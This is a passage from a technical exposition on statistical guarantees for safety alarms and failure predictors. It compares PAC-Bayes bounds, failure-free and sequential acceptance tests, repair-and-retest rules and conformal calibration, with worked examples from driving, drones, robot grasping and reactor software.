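P(largest gap over all t > w) ≤ 2e^(−2nw²)

Aryeh Dvoretzky, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved this in 1956 with an unspecified constant in front, and Pascal Massart showed in 1990 that the constant is 2. The right-hand side is then the same as in Hoeffding's inequality for one fixed alarm. So 18,450 unsafe events give a margin of one percentage point at every threshold at once, and the developer may look at the whole curve before picking a threshold.

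Neighbouring thresholds produce almost the same alarm. Moving the threshold from 2 metres to 2.1 changes the result only for events with a predicted distance between those values. The union bound ignores this overlap and counts each threshold as a new chance to be lucky. *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality* (Reeve, 2024) avoids this overcounting by sweeping the threshold along the score and tracking a quantity that behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. If the gambler starts with 1 unit, the probability of ending with at least 1/δ units is at most δ, and the same bound holds for the probability of ever reaching 1/δ during the game.

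Reeve's version also uses the lower variance of rare errors. If the developer considers only thresholds with a true miss rate of at most 10%, a one-sided margin of one percentage point requires about 5,200 unsafe events, the same number that the Chernoff bound requires for a single alarm that misses 10%. Hoeffding's inequality requires 15,000. If the developer considers all thresholds and the margin varies with the miss rate at each one, Reeve's bound has an extra logarithmic factor, which roughly triples the number of events required in samples of a few thousand.

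All of this assumes the score was fixed beforehand. *A uniform Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality* (Bartl and Mendelson, 2023) studies when a similar guarantee holds over a whole class of scores. Its guarantee contains an unspecified constant, so a tester can't use it to calculate a sample size.

### Why error-free candidates need fewer cases

Halving the margin takes four times the data in the formulas above, but less if some candidate makes no errors at all on the sample. An alarm with a true miss rate above ε catches all of n unsafe events with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). With k candidates, the union bound multiplies this by k, and setting the result equal to δ gives

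n = ln(k/δ) / ε

With a thousand candidate alarms and 95% confidence, about 200 unsafe events are enough to show that an alarm that missed none of them has a true miss rate below 5%. Lowering the limit to 2.5% takes about 400 events.

Langford attributes the difference to the variance, which falls towards zero as the error rate does. An approximation in the same tutorial covers both cases. If a fixed detector has an observed error rate of p̂, the upper limit on its true rate is at most

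p̂ + √(2p̂ ln(1/δ)/n) + 2 ln(1/δ)/n

The limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n when p̂ is zero, because the square-root term is then zero. If p̂ stays at, say, 5%, that term soon dominates as n grows, and the gap between the limit and p̂ shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n.

The rate that needs fewer samples applies in the original setting of "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in the 1980s and which assumes that one of the candidates is always right. Detectors of unsafe events rarely meet that assumption, though a developer can still reach zero misses by accepting more false alarms.

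### PAC-Bayes bounds, term by term

Neural networks have too many adjustable weights for the bounds above. PAC-Bayes bounds, which Alquier describes as a generalisation of the union bound, give useful numbers for some of them by replacing the single chosen detector with a probability distribution over detectors. In use, the system draws a detector at random from this distribution. The most common form is

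true error ≤ observed error + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N) )

and it holds with probability at least 1 − δ over samples of N cases.

P, called the prior, is a distribution over detectors that the developer fixes before seeing these N cases. It does not have to represent anyone's beliefs. Q, called the posterior, is the distribution after training. The developer can choose any Q because the bound holds for every Q at once. Both error rates in the formula are averages over detectors drawn from Q.

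KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions, the average of ln(Q/P) over detectors drawn from Q. It measures how far training has moved Q from the prior P. If P spreads its probability equally over k detectors and Q puts all of its probability on one of them, the divergence is ln k, the same term as in the union bound. For a neural network, P and Q usually give each weight a normal distribution. Shifting the mean of one weight's distribution by μ standard deviations adds μ²/2 to the divergence, so shifting a million weights by a tenth of a standard deviation each adds 5,000. With N = 10,000, this raises the bound by 50 percentage points.

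The remaining term, ln(2√N/δ), is needed for the bound to hold with probability at least 1 − δ whichever Q the developer chooses. It keeps the bound above the observed error even if training changes nothing and the divergence is zero. With N = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the term is ln 20,000, or 9.9, and the square root of 9.9/20,000 is 0.022. The bound is then 2.2 percentage points above the observed error, even when the observed error is zero.

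Most of this floor comes from a simplification. As *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (2020) explains, the square-root form is a loosened version of a bound on the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the observed and true error rates:

KL(observed error, true error) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√N/δ)) / N

According to *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023), John Langford and Matthias Seeger proved a version of this bound in 2001, and Andreas Maurer reduced its logarithmic term to the present size in 2004. Pinsker's inequality, KL(x, y) ≥ 2(x − y)², converts the bound to the square-root form but discards the information about variance. The two forms compare as follows for the same N and δ and zero divergence.

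| Observed error | Upper limit, square-root form | Upper limit, Kullback-Leibler form |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 7.2% | 6.0% |

The Kullback-Leibler form has no simple solution for the true error, but a computer can find it in an instant.

### Bounding both error rates of a learned failure predictor

Farid and colleagues used the square-root form to train neural networks that predict when a robot is about to fail. The robot follows a fixed control program, and the predictor processes the robot's camera images and may raise an alarm at any step. An alarm before a failure counts as a correct detection, and any alarm during a successful run counts as a false positive.

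Their basic bound covers total error, the share of all runs on which the predictor is wrong. They show with an example why this is insufficient. A robot fails when an observed number and an unobserved number, each drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1, add up to at least 1, which happens in 12.5% of runs. Failure is never more likely than success, whatever the observed number is, so the predictor with the lowest total error never raises an alarm and misses every failure, however much training data it has.

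They therefore bound a weighted sum of the false-negative and false-positive rates, and the developer chooses the weights. With all the weight on misses, and failures rarer than successes, their bound becomes

true miss rate ≤ observed miss rate + (5/3)√((1 − p) ln(2/δ) / (Np)) + (1/p)√((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N))

where p is a cautious low estimate of the share of runs that fail. The term with 5/3 allows for uncertainty about that share, and the last term is the ordinary PAC-Bayes margin divided by p.

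For the drone experiments, Farid and colleagues trained the prior on 10,000 simulated obstacle courses and then minimised the bound on another 10,000. The standard setting placed obstacles at random, and the occluded setting added obstacles that the drone could not see from its starting point. For a robot arm that picks up mugs, they used 5,000 simulated scenes for each step and three control programs of different quality. They give numerical bounds for total error and plot the bounds on the false-positive and false-negative rates as curves.

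| Setting | Runs that fail | Bound on total error | True total error (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, standard | 25.3% | 12.8% | 10.1% |
| Drone, occluded | 51.4% | 15.4% | 12.5% |
| Arm, best program | 12.4% | 8.7% | 5.8% |
| Arm, middle program | 22.3% | 13.0% | 10.1% |
| Arm, worst program | 48.5% | 14.2% | 11.8% |

The bounds are 2.4 to 2.9 points above the true errors. At δ = 0.01 the floor alone would be 2.2 points for the drone and 3.1 for the arm, so training on the second half of the data probably moved the predictor very little from its prior. Most of the learning must have happened on the first half, which doesn't count towards N.

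Farid and colleagues also flew a real drone 15 times in each setting. The predictor missed none of the 11 crashes that would have happened and raised three false alarms. With so few crashes, the true miss rate could still be as high as 24% at 95% confidence. With the middle program, the predictor for the real arm was wrong in 4 of 30 trials, or 13.3%, slightly above the bound of 13.0%. Farid and colleagues suggest that chance or differences between simulated and real images caused this, but 30 trials are too few to tell.

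Failures were common in all of these experiments. If only one run in 1,000 failed, a predictor that never issued a warning would have a total error of just 0.1 percentage points, far below the 2.2-point floor, so a bound on total error could not distinguish a good predictor from a useless one. Farid and colleagues acknowledge that failures this rare may require a very large number of training samples.

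They also say that, at a given confidence level, their weighted bound needs only a fixed number of cases from the rarer class, because those cases provide the information. This holds for the term with 5/3, in which Np is the number of failed runs. But when the number of failures is fixed, the last term still contains an extra factor of 1/√p. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, with zero divergence and δ = 0.01, reducing that term to 5 points takes about 3.3 billion runs, including 3.3 million failures.

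Their intuition about the rarer class is still right. The control program determines which runs fail, regardless of the predictor, so the failed runs are independent draws from all possible failures. A developer can apply the ordinary PAC-Bayes bound to the failed runs alone, replacing N with M, the number of failures. A floor of 5 points then requires about 1,800 failures, or 1.8 million runs at the same prevalence.

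More recent theory may help with both problems. Seldin's textbook includes a "split-kl" inequality for quantities that take a few distinct values. It fits the weighted error because each run contributes zero, one fixed amount for a miss, or another for a false alarm. *Recursive PAC-Bayes* (Seldin, 2025) presents a way to update the prior in several steps, which could make better use of the data than setting half of it aside for a prior. These are general tools for learning, and a developer would still need examples of failures to use them.

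### A fresh test set, used once

A developer can avoid all these corrections by training on one set of cases and testing the finished detector on another. The test cases played no part in producing the detector, so it counts as fixed and the exact binomial interval applies. Langford recommends this as standard practice and calls the resulting bound "essentially, perfectly tight".

On the standard drone task, suppose a predictor trained on the first 10,000 courses were wrong on 10.1% of the second 10,000. The 99% upper limit on its error rate would be 10.8%, compared with the PAC-Bayes bound of 12.8%. A predictor trained on half the courses might be somewhat less accurate, but its error rate would have to rise by about two percentage points before PAC-Bayes gave the lower bound.

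The difference is larger for the miss rate. About 2,530 of those 10,000 runs end in a crash. If the predictor misses 10% of the crashes, the upper limits at δ = 0.01 exceed 10% by the following amounts, assuming zero divergence for the PAC-Bayes bounds.

| Method | Margin above the observed miss rate |
|---|---|
| Weighted bound of Farid and colleagues | at least 15 points |
| PAC-Bayes on the crashes alone, square-root form | 4.3 points |
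| PAC-Bayes on the crashes alone, Kullback-Leibler form | 2.8 points |
| Clopper-Pearson on a fresh test set | 1.5 points |

Whether a dataset counts as a test set depends on how it is used, as Seldin's textbook points out. If the developer tests five finished alarms on the same set and keeps the best, the union bound applies again with k = 5. It also applies if the tester answers only "pass" or "fail" and the developer revises the alarm after each failure, up to a total of five attempts. But if the tester reveals which events the alarm missed, the developer can add a rule for exactly those events, and counting the attempts no longer gives a valid correction. The developer can still train the score on one set and choose its threshold on the test set with few extra samples, because of the DKW inequality.

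Reserving data for a fresh test set leaves less for training. If a developer with 1,800 unsafe events reserves half for the test, the detector trains on 900, and the margin around a 5% miss rate is 1.4 points, compared with 1 point if all 1,800 were used for testing. Langford notes that for some learning problems, adding the test cases to the training set would take the detector from guessing to making no errors. In Langford's experiments on small public data sets, a bound calculated from the training data was sometimes tighter than one from a test on a reserved fifth of the cases.

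## Certifying an upper limit instead of estimating the rate

Certifying that a finished alarm misses fewer than 5% of unsafe events takes far fewer fresh events than estimating its miss rate to within one percentage point. But good alarms often fail the version of the test that uses the fewest events.

### The failure-free test

In a failure-free test, the alarm passes only if it catches all n unsafe events. An alarm with a true miss rate of p does this with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, if the events are independent. Among alarms that miss a share ε or more, one that misses exactly ε has the best chance of passing, so the tester chooses n to make that chance small enough:

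(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ε)), which is about ln(1/δ)/ε when ε is small.

Certifying a miss rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence requires 59 unsafe events, all of them caught. An alarm that misses exactly 5% of unsafe events would catch 58 in a row 5.1% of the time and 59 in a row 4.8% of the time, so 59 is the smallest number that brings the chance below 5%. Estimating a 5% miss rate to within one percentage point took about 1,825 events. At the same confidence, a limit of 1% takes 299 events and a limit of 0.1% takes 2,995. Raising the confidence to 99% for the 5% limit takes 90.

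Since ln(1/0.05) is almost exactly 3, the tester needs about 3/ε events for 95% confidence. Equivalently, after n events without a miss, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 3/n, which is known as the "rule of three". In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule for samples of more than 30 to surgeons who report operations without complications. For example, a surgeon who has never cut a bile duct in 300 operations can rule out only rates above about 1%.

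### Plans that allow some misses

A single miss fails the alarm in this test, but the tester can choose a larger sample and allow up to c misses. The required n is then the smallest for which an alarm exactly at the limit would have c misses or fewer with probability at most δ. The binomial distribution gives this probability as the sum, over k from 0 to c, of

C(n, k) × εᵏ × (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k events the alarm misses. With one miss allowed and 93 events, the chance of no misses is 0.95⁹³, or 0.85%, and the chance of exactly one is 93 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹², or 4.15%. The total is just under 5%, whereas 92 events would give 5.2%. The same calculation for two misses gives 124 events.

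### Why good alarms fail

An alarm with a true miss rate of 1% is well under the 5% limit, but its probability of catching 59 unsafe events in a row is 0.99⁵⁹, or 55%, so it fails the failure-free test almost half the time. To pass 95% of the time, an alarm must have a miss rate below about 0.09%.

The 95% confidence doesn't protect against rejecting a good alarm, because δ bounds only the chance of accepting one whose miss rate exceeds the limit. Engineers who inspect manufactured goods call the chance of accepting a bad product the consumer's risk and the chance of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. Allowing more misses in a correspondingly larger sample lowers the producer's risk while keeping the consumer's risk at 5%.

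| Misses allowed | Unsafe events needed | Chance that a 1% alarm passes | Chance that a 2% alarm passes | Miss rate that passes 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% | 30% | 0.09% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% | 44% | 0.38% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% | 55% | 0.66% |
| 3 | 153 | 93% | 63% | 0.90% |
| 4 | 181 | 96% | 70% | 1.1% |

A developer who expects a miss rate of 1% and wants at least a 95% chance of passing therefore needs 181 unsafe events, three times the advertised 59. At a true miss rate of 2%, the number rises to about 390, with 12 misses allowed. At 4% it is about 4,650, more than it takes to estimate the rate to within one percentage point, so certifying saves samples only when the alarm's true miss rate is well below the limit.

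Truett (2013), in *Using Operating Characteristic (OC) Curves to Balance Cost and Risk*, criticises US military testing for setting one required level and ignoring this gap. If a system may fail on at most 10% of tasks and the plan allows one failure in 50 trials, a system that fails on 5% passes only 28% of the time. Allowing two failures raises this to 54%, but it also raises the consumer's risk, the chance of passing a system that fails on 10%, from 3.4% to 11.2%. Truett recommends setting two levels, one that should usually pass and one that should usually fail. If these are failure rates of 10% and 20%, and the chance of a wrong decision is at most 10% at each, the plan needs 86 trials and allows 12 failures.

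### Testing until the result looks good

Suppose the alarm misses one of its 59 events. The tester could collect 34 more and, if the alarm catches them all, claim a pass under the plan that allows one miss in 93 events. But an alarm whose miss rate is exactly at the limit already had a 4.8% chance of passing at 59 events, and the extension raises its total chance to 7.5%. Another extension, to 124 events with two misses allowed, raises it to 9.3%. If the tester is willing to keep extending without end, such an alarm is certain to pass.

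Ordinary confidence intervals have the same weakness, because each is valid only at a sample size chosen in advance. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) calls peeking at the data to choose that size a form of "p-hacking". *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) notes that if an experimenter keeps recomputing such intervals, eventually no single value lies in all of them. In simulated comparisons of robot control programs, *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) found that applying a standard fixed-sample test repeatedly pushed its error rate above the limit, while three methods designed for repeated looks stayed within theirs.

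Sequential tests let the tester check the result after every event. *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales* (2020) describes Abraham Wald's likelihood ratio test as the most straightforward way to get results that hold whenever the tester stops. To use it here, the tester picks a plausible miss rate for the alarm, say 1%, and keeps a running score that starts at 1. The tester multiplies the score by 0.99/0.95, or 1.042, after each caught event and by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2, after each miss. The alarm passes when the score reaches 20.

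For an alarm exactly at the 5% limit, the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, so by Ville's inequality it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The chance is even lower for a worse alarm, because the game is then unfavourable. The risk of wrongly certifying an alarm is therefore at most 5% over the whole test, however often the tester checks the score.

With this test, an alarm without misses must catch 73 events in a row to pass, instead of 59. Each miss adds about 40 events, so the alarm needs 113 with one miss and 153 with two, compared with 93 and 124 in the fixed plans. But the tester doesn't have to decide beforehand how many misses to allow. An alarm that misses 1% is certain to pass eventually, after about 120 events on average, whereas it still has a 4% chance of failing the fixed plan with 181 events. The guarantee holds even if the 1% guess is wrong,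 but the alarm may then be less likely to pass. One that truly misses 3% meets the limit but has only about an even chance of ever passing. Wald's full version also has a lower boundary, at which the tester stops the test and rejects the alarm.

A tester who wants an estimate can use a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals, one for each sample size. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) defines it as a series in which all the intervals simultaneously contain the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. The tester can build the sequence by playing a betting game like the one above against every possible miss rate and keeping the rates against which the score is still below 1/δ. The rates dropped are those a sequential test would reject, and *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) sets out this equivalence in general.

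Mathis and Waudby-Smith (2026) explain in *Confidence Horizons* that a confidence sequence is wider than an ordinary interval because it spreads its 5% failure probability over infinitely many sample sizes, including sizes no tester could reach, instead of applying it all to one. The intervals they propose are valid only between a chosen starting size and a chosen maximum, so they can be narrower than a confidence sequence. If the maximum is ten times the starting size and the tester may check the results at any point in between, the interval extends about 2.8 standard errors on either side of the estimate instead of the usual 1.96. Reaching a given width then takes about twice as many cases as it would if the tester checked only once. The method relies on a large-sample approximation, so it doesn't suit a test that ends after two or three misses.

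### Repair and retest

When an alarm misses an unsafe event in a test, developers usually look for the cause, fix it and ask for another test. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, studied how long that next test should be. Their example was software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The utility company wanted to show, at 99% confidence, that the software would fail on fewer than one in 1,000 demands, which takes 4,603 simulated demands without a failure. A regulator would not accept software with a known fault, so the software had to be repaired after any failure.

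One proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and repeat the original test. This ignores the earlier failure as well as the earlier successes, so it is less cautious than it sounds. If the developer can repeat the test without limit, even unchanged software will eventually pass. In the car alarm example, an alarm exactly at the 5% limit has a 50% chance of passing at least one of 14 tests, each using 59 new events.

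Littlewood and Wright instead count all the demands since testing began. They assume that a repair leaves the failure rate unchanged, because nobody knows how much the removed fault contributed to it. Their Bayesian calculation treats all failure rates as equally plausible before the test. To pass, the software needs 4,602 demands in total with no failures, 6,635 with one failure or 8,402 with two. If it fails on the 1,000th demand, it must complete another 5,635 without failing, which is longer than the original test. If it fails on the 4,602nd, it must complete another 2,033. The corresponding totals for the car alarm are roughly 59, 93 and 124 events, as in the fixed plans. A miss on the 10th event would require 83 more catches in a row, and a miss on the 50th would require 43.

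Littlewood and Wright note that ordinary confidence limits give the same totals plus one. But using those totals one after another is the repeated testing described above. If repairs change nothing, software that fails on exactly one in 1,000 demands has a 1.6% chance of passing when the developer gets a second test and a 2.0% chance with a third, instead of the intended 1%. The tester's stopping point doesn't affect the Bayesian calculation, but the result depends on the prior judgement about which rates were plausible.

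Littlewood and Wright prefer a requirement about future performance, such as a 99% chance of no failure in the next 46 demands. Meeting this requirement also takes 4,602 demands if none fails, but 9,229 if one does. Under this rule, the test after a failure is always longer than the original test.

None of these calculations covers a repair that makes the software worse, as Littlewood and Wright acknowledge. A tester can allow for that by testing each version on new events and giving it a smaller share of δ than the last. If the first version gets half of the 5%, the next a quarter and so on, successive versions of the car alarm must catch 72, 86 and 99 events in a row. The chance of ever approving a version that exceeds the limit is then at most 5%, even if repairs make the software worse.

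The prior matters too. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) let an assessor state only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as the probability that the failure rate lies in a given range. They then find the prior consistent with these beliefs that gives the lowest chance of failure-free operation. They also cite earlier results in which small departures from independence between demands significantly changed the conclusions.

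### What a pass leaves unknown

A pass does not show how far below the limit the miss rate lies, so an insurer who treats the 5% limit as the actual rate may greatly overestimate the remaining crashes. The limit also does not directly predict how the alarm will perform. Under the prior that Littlewood and Wright use, an alarm that has just caught 59 in a row has only about a 50% chance of catching all of the next 59.

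Upper limits are also a poor basis for comparing alarms. If one alarm misses none of 59 events and another misses two of 500, their 95% upper limits are 5% and 1.3%, but the difference comes from the sample sizes, and the alarm with the higher limit may never miss anything. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that using the rule of three to compare medical interventions can give incoherent assessments, and that combining several limits compounds their pessimism. For example, if a crash requires both a missed alarm and an independent brake failure, and each system had no failures in 59 cases, multiplying their limits gives 0.25%. If the true combined rate were that high, the chance of both systems passing would be at most 0.24%, far below the 5% that a 95% limit allows.

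Comparing two alarms requires a separate test of the difference between them. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* uses sequential methods to make this kind of comparison between robot control programs judged by success or failure. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential comparison to more informative scores, which can reduce the number of trials.

An alarm that always sounds would also pass, so the tester must measure the false-positive rate on safe clips too. If the tester found the 59 unsafe events in ordinary driving, at one per 1,000 clips, the same recordings contain about 59,000 safe clips, enough to estimate a 1% false-positive rate to within 0.08 percentage points. A tester who staged the events on a track must record ordinary driving separately.

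## Setting the alarm threshold by conformal calibration

Showing with 95% confidence that a finished alarm misses at most 5% of unsafe events takes at least 59 such events. A developer who can still move the threshold needs only 19 to guarantee a 5% limit, but this guarantee holds on average over calibration sets and new events. It does not give 95% confidence that the particular alarm obtained meets the limit. The method comes from conformal prediction, a family of techniques that compare a new case with earlier ones by rank, which Vladimir Vovk and others have developed since the late 1990s. Luo and colleagues adapted these techniques to alarms.

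### The alarm rule

The developer starts with labelled cases that were not used to build the prediction program. The program predicts a safety score for each case, such as the distance to the nearest car, and the label records whether the case was actually unsafe. The developer leaves out the safe cases and sorts the M unsafe ones by predicted score.

In use, the alarm finds the position that a new case's score would take in this sorted list. A low position means that the new case looks more dangerous than most of the known unsafe events, so the alarm sounds. It stays silent only if the score lands in one of the top k positions, where

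k = ε(M + 1), rounded down

Suppose the developer has 19 unsafe clips, with predicted distances from 0.4 to 3.6 metres. At a 5% limit, k is 0.05 × 20 = 1, so the threshold is the largest of these distances, 3.6 metres, and the alarm stays silent only when a new predicted distance is larger than that. With 99 unsafe clips, k would be 5 and the threshold would be the fifth-largest predicted distance.

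In Luo and colleagues' version of the rule, the alarm sounds when (N + 1)/(M + 1) is at most 1 − ε′, where N is how many of the M unsafe scores are lower than the new one and ε′ is the limit ε minus 1/(M + 1). This differs from the version above only when ε(M + 1) is a whole number, and in that case it allows one fewer silent position. With exactly 19 events and a 5% limit, their alarm always sounds, so the rule needs a twentieth event to be useful. When scores tie, they rank the new case among the tied scores at random.

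### The proof from exchangeability

Suppose the new case is in fact unsafe. Call its score S and the calibration scores S₁ to S_M. If the new event is exchangeable with the calibration events, every ordering of the M + 1 scores is equally likely. Let R be the position of S counted from the top. Then

P(R = r) = 1/(M + 1) for every r from 1 to M + 1

The alarm misses the event only when R is at most k, so

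P(miss) = k/(M + 1) ≤ ε

In the example, the 19 calibration distances and the new one are like numbers on 20 shuffled cards. The chance that the new event's card has the largest number is 1 in 20, whatever the numbers are. The proof therefore doesn't depend on how the distances are distributed or how accurate the prediction program is.

The shuffle includes the calibration clips as well as the new event, so the 5% miss rate is an average over all possible draws of the 19 clips. If the 19 clips all happen to be easy ones, the threshold will be too low and the alarm will miss more than 5% of later events. Other draws give an alarm that misses less than 5%.

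### How many unsafe events the rule needs

The alarm can stay silent only if k is at least 1, which requires

M ≥ 1/ε − 1

Conformal calibration needs at least 19 unsafe events for a false-negative limit of 5%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. With fewer, the alarm always sounds.

Luo and colleagues recommend a larger sample of about 1.5/ε − 1, or roughly 30 events at a 5% limit, and report that this is enough for a low false-positive rate. But the extra events do not reduce false alarms on their own. With 19 to 38 events, k is 1 and the threshold is the largest predicted distance in the set. The largest of 30 distances tends to be higher than the largest of 19, so the alarm sounds more often and its average miss rate falls to 1/31, or 3.2%. The threshold can move down to the second-largest distance only once there are 39 events.

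Safe cases don't affect the threshold, so their share of the calibration set doesn't matter. Luo and colleagues checked this by deleting safe clips from their calibration data, and the results stayed much the same. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) likewise calibrates a robot's intervention threshold only on runs that ended in a spill.

The same argument works with the classes exchanged. A developer who has no examples of failure can rank new cases against normal runs and sound the alarm only for the most unusual ones, which limits the false-positive rate. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) calibrates a detector this way for two-armed robots, and *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) does so for robots that follow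 written instructions. The threshold guarantees nothing about misses, because a detector that gave every failure a score typical of normal runs would meet the limit on false alarms and still miss nearly all failures.

### What a poor score costs

Suppose the program ignored the road and produced a random number as its predicted distance. A new unsafe event would still be equally likely to take any of the 20 positions, so the alarm would still miss 5% of unsafe events on average. But a safe clip would also be equally likely to take any position, so the alarm would sound on 95% of safe clips.

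With a more useful score, the threshold must still be above nearly all the unsafe scores, including those from events where the program badly overestimated the distance. If the program makes such mistakes more often than the limit allows, the threshold rises until the alarm also goes off for many safe clips. The developer can then improve the program and calibrate again.

### A floor under the false-positive rate

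With too few unsafe events, even a perfect score cannot prevent false alarms. Luo and colleagues prove that an alarm whose decision depends only on the ordering of the scores, and which guarantees a miss rate of at most ε for any distribution, has a false-positive rate of at least

1 − (1 + M)ε

The proof is about an alarm that decides by position with probability γ and otherwise always sounds. If the alarm is ever silent, it stays silent with probability γ in at least one position. A new unsafe event takes that position with probability 1/(M + 1), so the miss rate is at least γ/(M + 1). Keeping the miss rate within ε therefore requires γ to be at most (M + 1)ε. The alarm sounds regardless of position with probability 1 − γ, for safe and unsafe cases alike, so it raises a false alarm on at least 1 − (M + 1)ε of the safe cases.

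| Limit on the miss rate | Fewest unsafe events for the rule to work | Lowest possible false-positive rate with 30 events |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 0% |
| 5% | 19 | 0% |
| 2% | 49 | 38% |
| 1% | 99 | 69% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 96.9% |

With a limit of 0.1% and 30 examples, the alarm therefore sounds on at least 96.9% of safe clips. Thirty examples give almost no information about the one unsafe event in a thousand that looks safest to the program, so the alarm has to sound nearly always to allow for it. Where the table shows 0%, the bound imposes no restriction.

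Luo and colleagues conjecture that the bound also holds for alarms that use the scores' values and not only their order. A developer who assumes a particular shape for the score distribution can get below the bound, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption.

### Tests on driving and grasping

Luo and colleagues tested the rule on two collections of recorded driving. nuScenes has 952 scenes of 20 seconds from Boston and Singapore, and the Lyft collection has about 16,000 scenes of 25 seconds. An existing program, Trajectron++, predicted where the other road users would go. The score was the predicted distance to the nearest road user, adjusted so that vehicles in the car's direction of travel counted as closer than those to its side. Luo and colleagues explain that this score behaves much like the time to a collision but changes smoothly, while the time to a collision is infinite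 unless two vehicles are exactly on course to collide.

The experiments used one randomly chosen trajectory from each scene, because trajectories within a scene are correlated, and averaged the results over 100 random splits into calibration and test data. The calibration sets contained 50 to 70 unsafe events for nuScenes and about 50 for Lyft. The average miss rate never exceeded the guaranteed limit and was within one or two percentage points of the target. On nuScenes, the false-positive rate was well below 1%.

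The miss rates are weaker evidence than they look, because shuffling the data before each split makes the calibration and test events exchangeable, so the guarantee was bound to hold if the code was correct. The experiment gives no evidence about a new city or another season. The false-positive rate is more informative, because no theorem ensures that it will be low. But the nuScenes calibration split has only 105 scenes, so 50 to 70 unsafe events would mean that about half to two-thirds of the trajectories counted as unsafe. If so, the false-positive rate of under 1% comes from only about 100 safe scenes and depends on a definition of "unsafe" much broader than a near-crash. On Lyft, by contrast, about 50 unsafe events in some 2,400 calibration scenes is about 2%.

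Luo and colleagues also measured how much the miss rate varied between the 100 divisions of the Lyft data. At a limit of 6%, the variance was 0.0014, which they call very low and take as a sign that misses do not come in groups. That is a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points, so many of the divisions must have had miss rates above the limit. With about 50 calibration and 50 test events, independent misses would produce a standard deviation of four to five points by chance, so the result fits their interpretation. However, taking one trajectory per scene had already removed any grouping of misses within a scene, so the test could not detect it.

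Luo and colleagues' other experiment used a simulated robot arm that picks up objects. The score was an existing neural network's estimate of the probability that a grasp would succeed. A grasp that would fail counted as unsafe. They had about 500,000 attempts and used half of them for calibration, far more than the rule needs.

| Limit on the miss rate | Failed grasps missed | Good grasps flagged |
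|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 10% | 4% |

With so much data, the false alarms probably come almost entirely from the overlap between the scores of good and bad grasps. Halving the limit on the miss rate from 10% to 5% nearly triples the false alarms. Luo and colleagues then degraded the score by mixing in random noise, first as a quarter of the score and then as half. The miss rate stayed within the limit, but the false-positive rate rose. When the score was pure noise, the alarm flagged 90% to 95% of good grasps, as the argument about random scores predicts.

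### Conformal risk control for errors of degree

An alarm either catches an unsafe event or misses it, but other errors come in degrees. For example, a program that outlines tumours in medical images may leave out a tenth of one tumour and half of another. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to any loss that has a known maximum B and never rises when the developer makes the program more cautious.

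Let λ be the setting that controls caution, and let Lᵢ(λ) be the loss on calibration case i. The developer chooses the least cautious λ for which

(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B)/(n + 1) ≤ ε

Adding B amounts to assuming that the new case will have the worst possible loss, so the average loss over all n + 1 cases, including the new one, is at most ε. Because the cases are exchangeable, the new case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, and its expected loss is also at most ε. The full proof compares the chosen setting with the one the developer would have picked knowing the new loss. The chosen setting is at least as cautious, so its loss on the new case is no higher.

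If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, the formula allows at most ε(M + 1) − 1 misses in the calibration set, which is the same as the alarm rule. A graded loss can also weight misses by severity. Suppose a missed serious crash counts as 1 and a missed scrape as 0.1. With 39 unsafe events and a limit of 5%, the total loss in the calibration set can be up to 0.05 × 40 − 1 = 1, so the developer can accept one missed serious crash or ten missed scrapes.

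Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of gut polyps, using 1,000 calibration images and a 10% limit on the average share of each polyp that the program misses. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. They also prove that, for independent cases and losses that vary smoothly enough, the expected loss is at most 2B/(n + 1) below the limit, so it stays close to the limit when n is large.

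The guarantee fails if more caution can increase the loss. Iqbal and Kumar (2026), in *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?*, encountered this problem with simulated walking robots that had damaged joints, extra loads or slippery feet. A planner either chose the fastest route that the robot seemed able to complete with an adjustable safety margin, or declined the mission. The loss was the share of missions on which it chose a route that the robot could not reliably complete. Raising the margin can increase this loss by making the planner switch from a good route to a bad one. Iqbal and Kumar therefore used a correction proposed by Angelopoulos and colleagues, which replaces each robot's loss at a given margin with its highest loss at that margin or any larger one.

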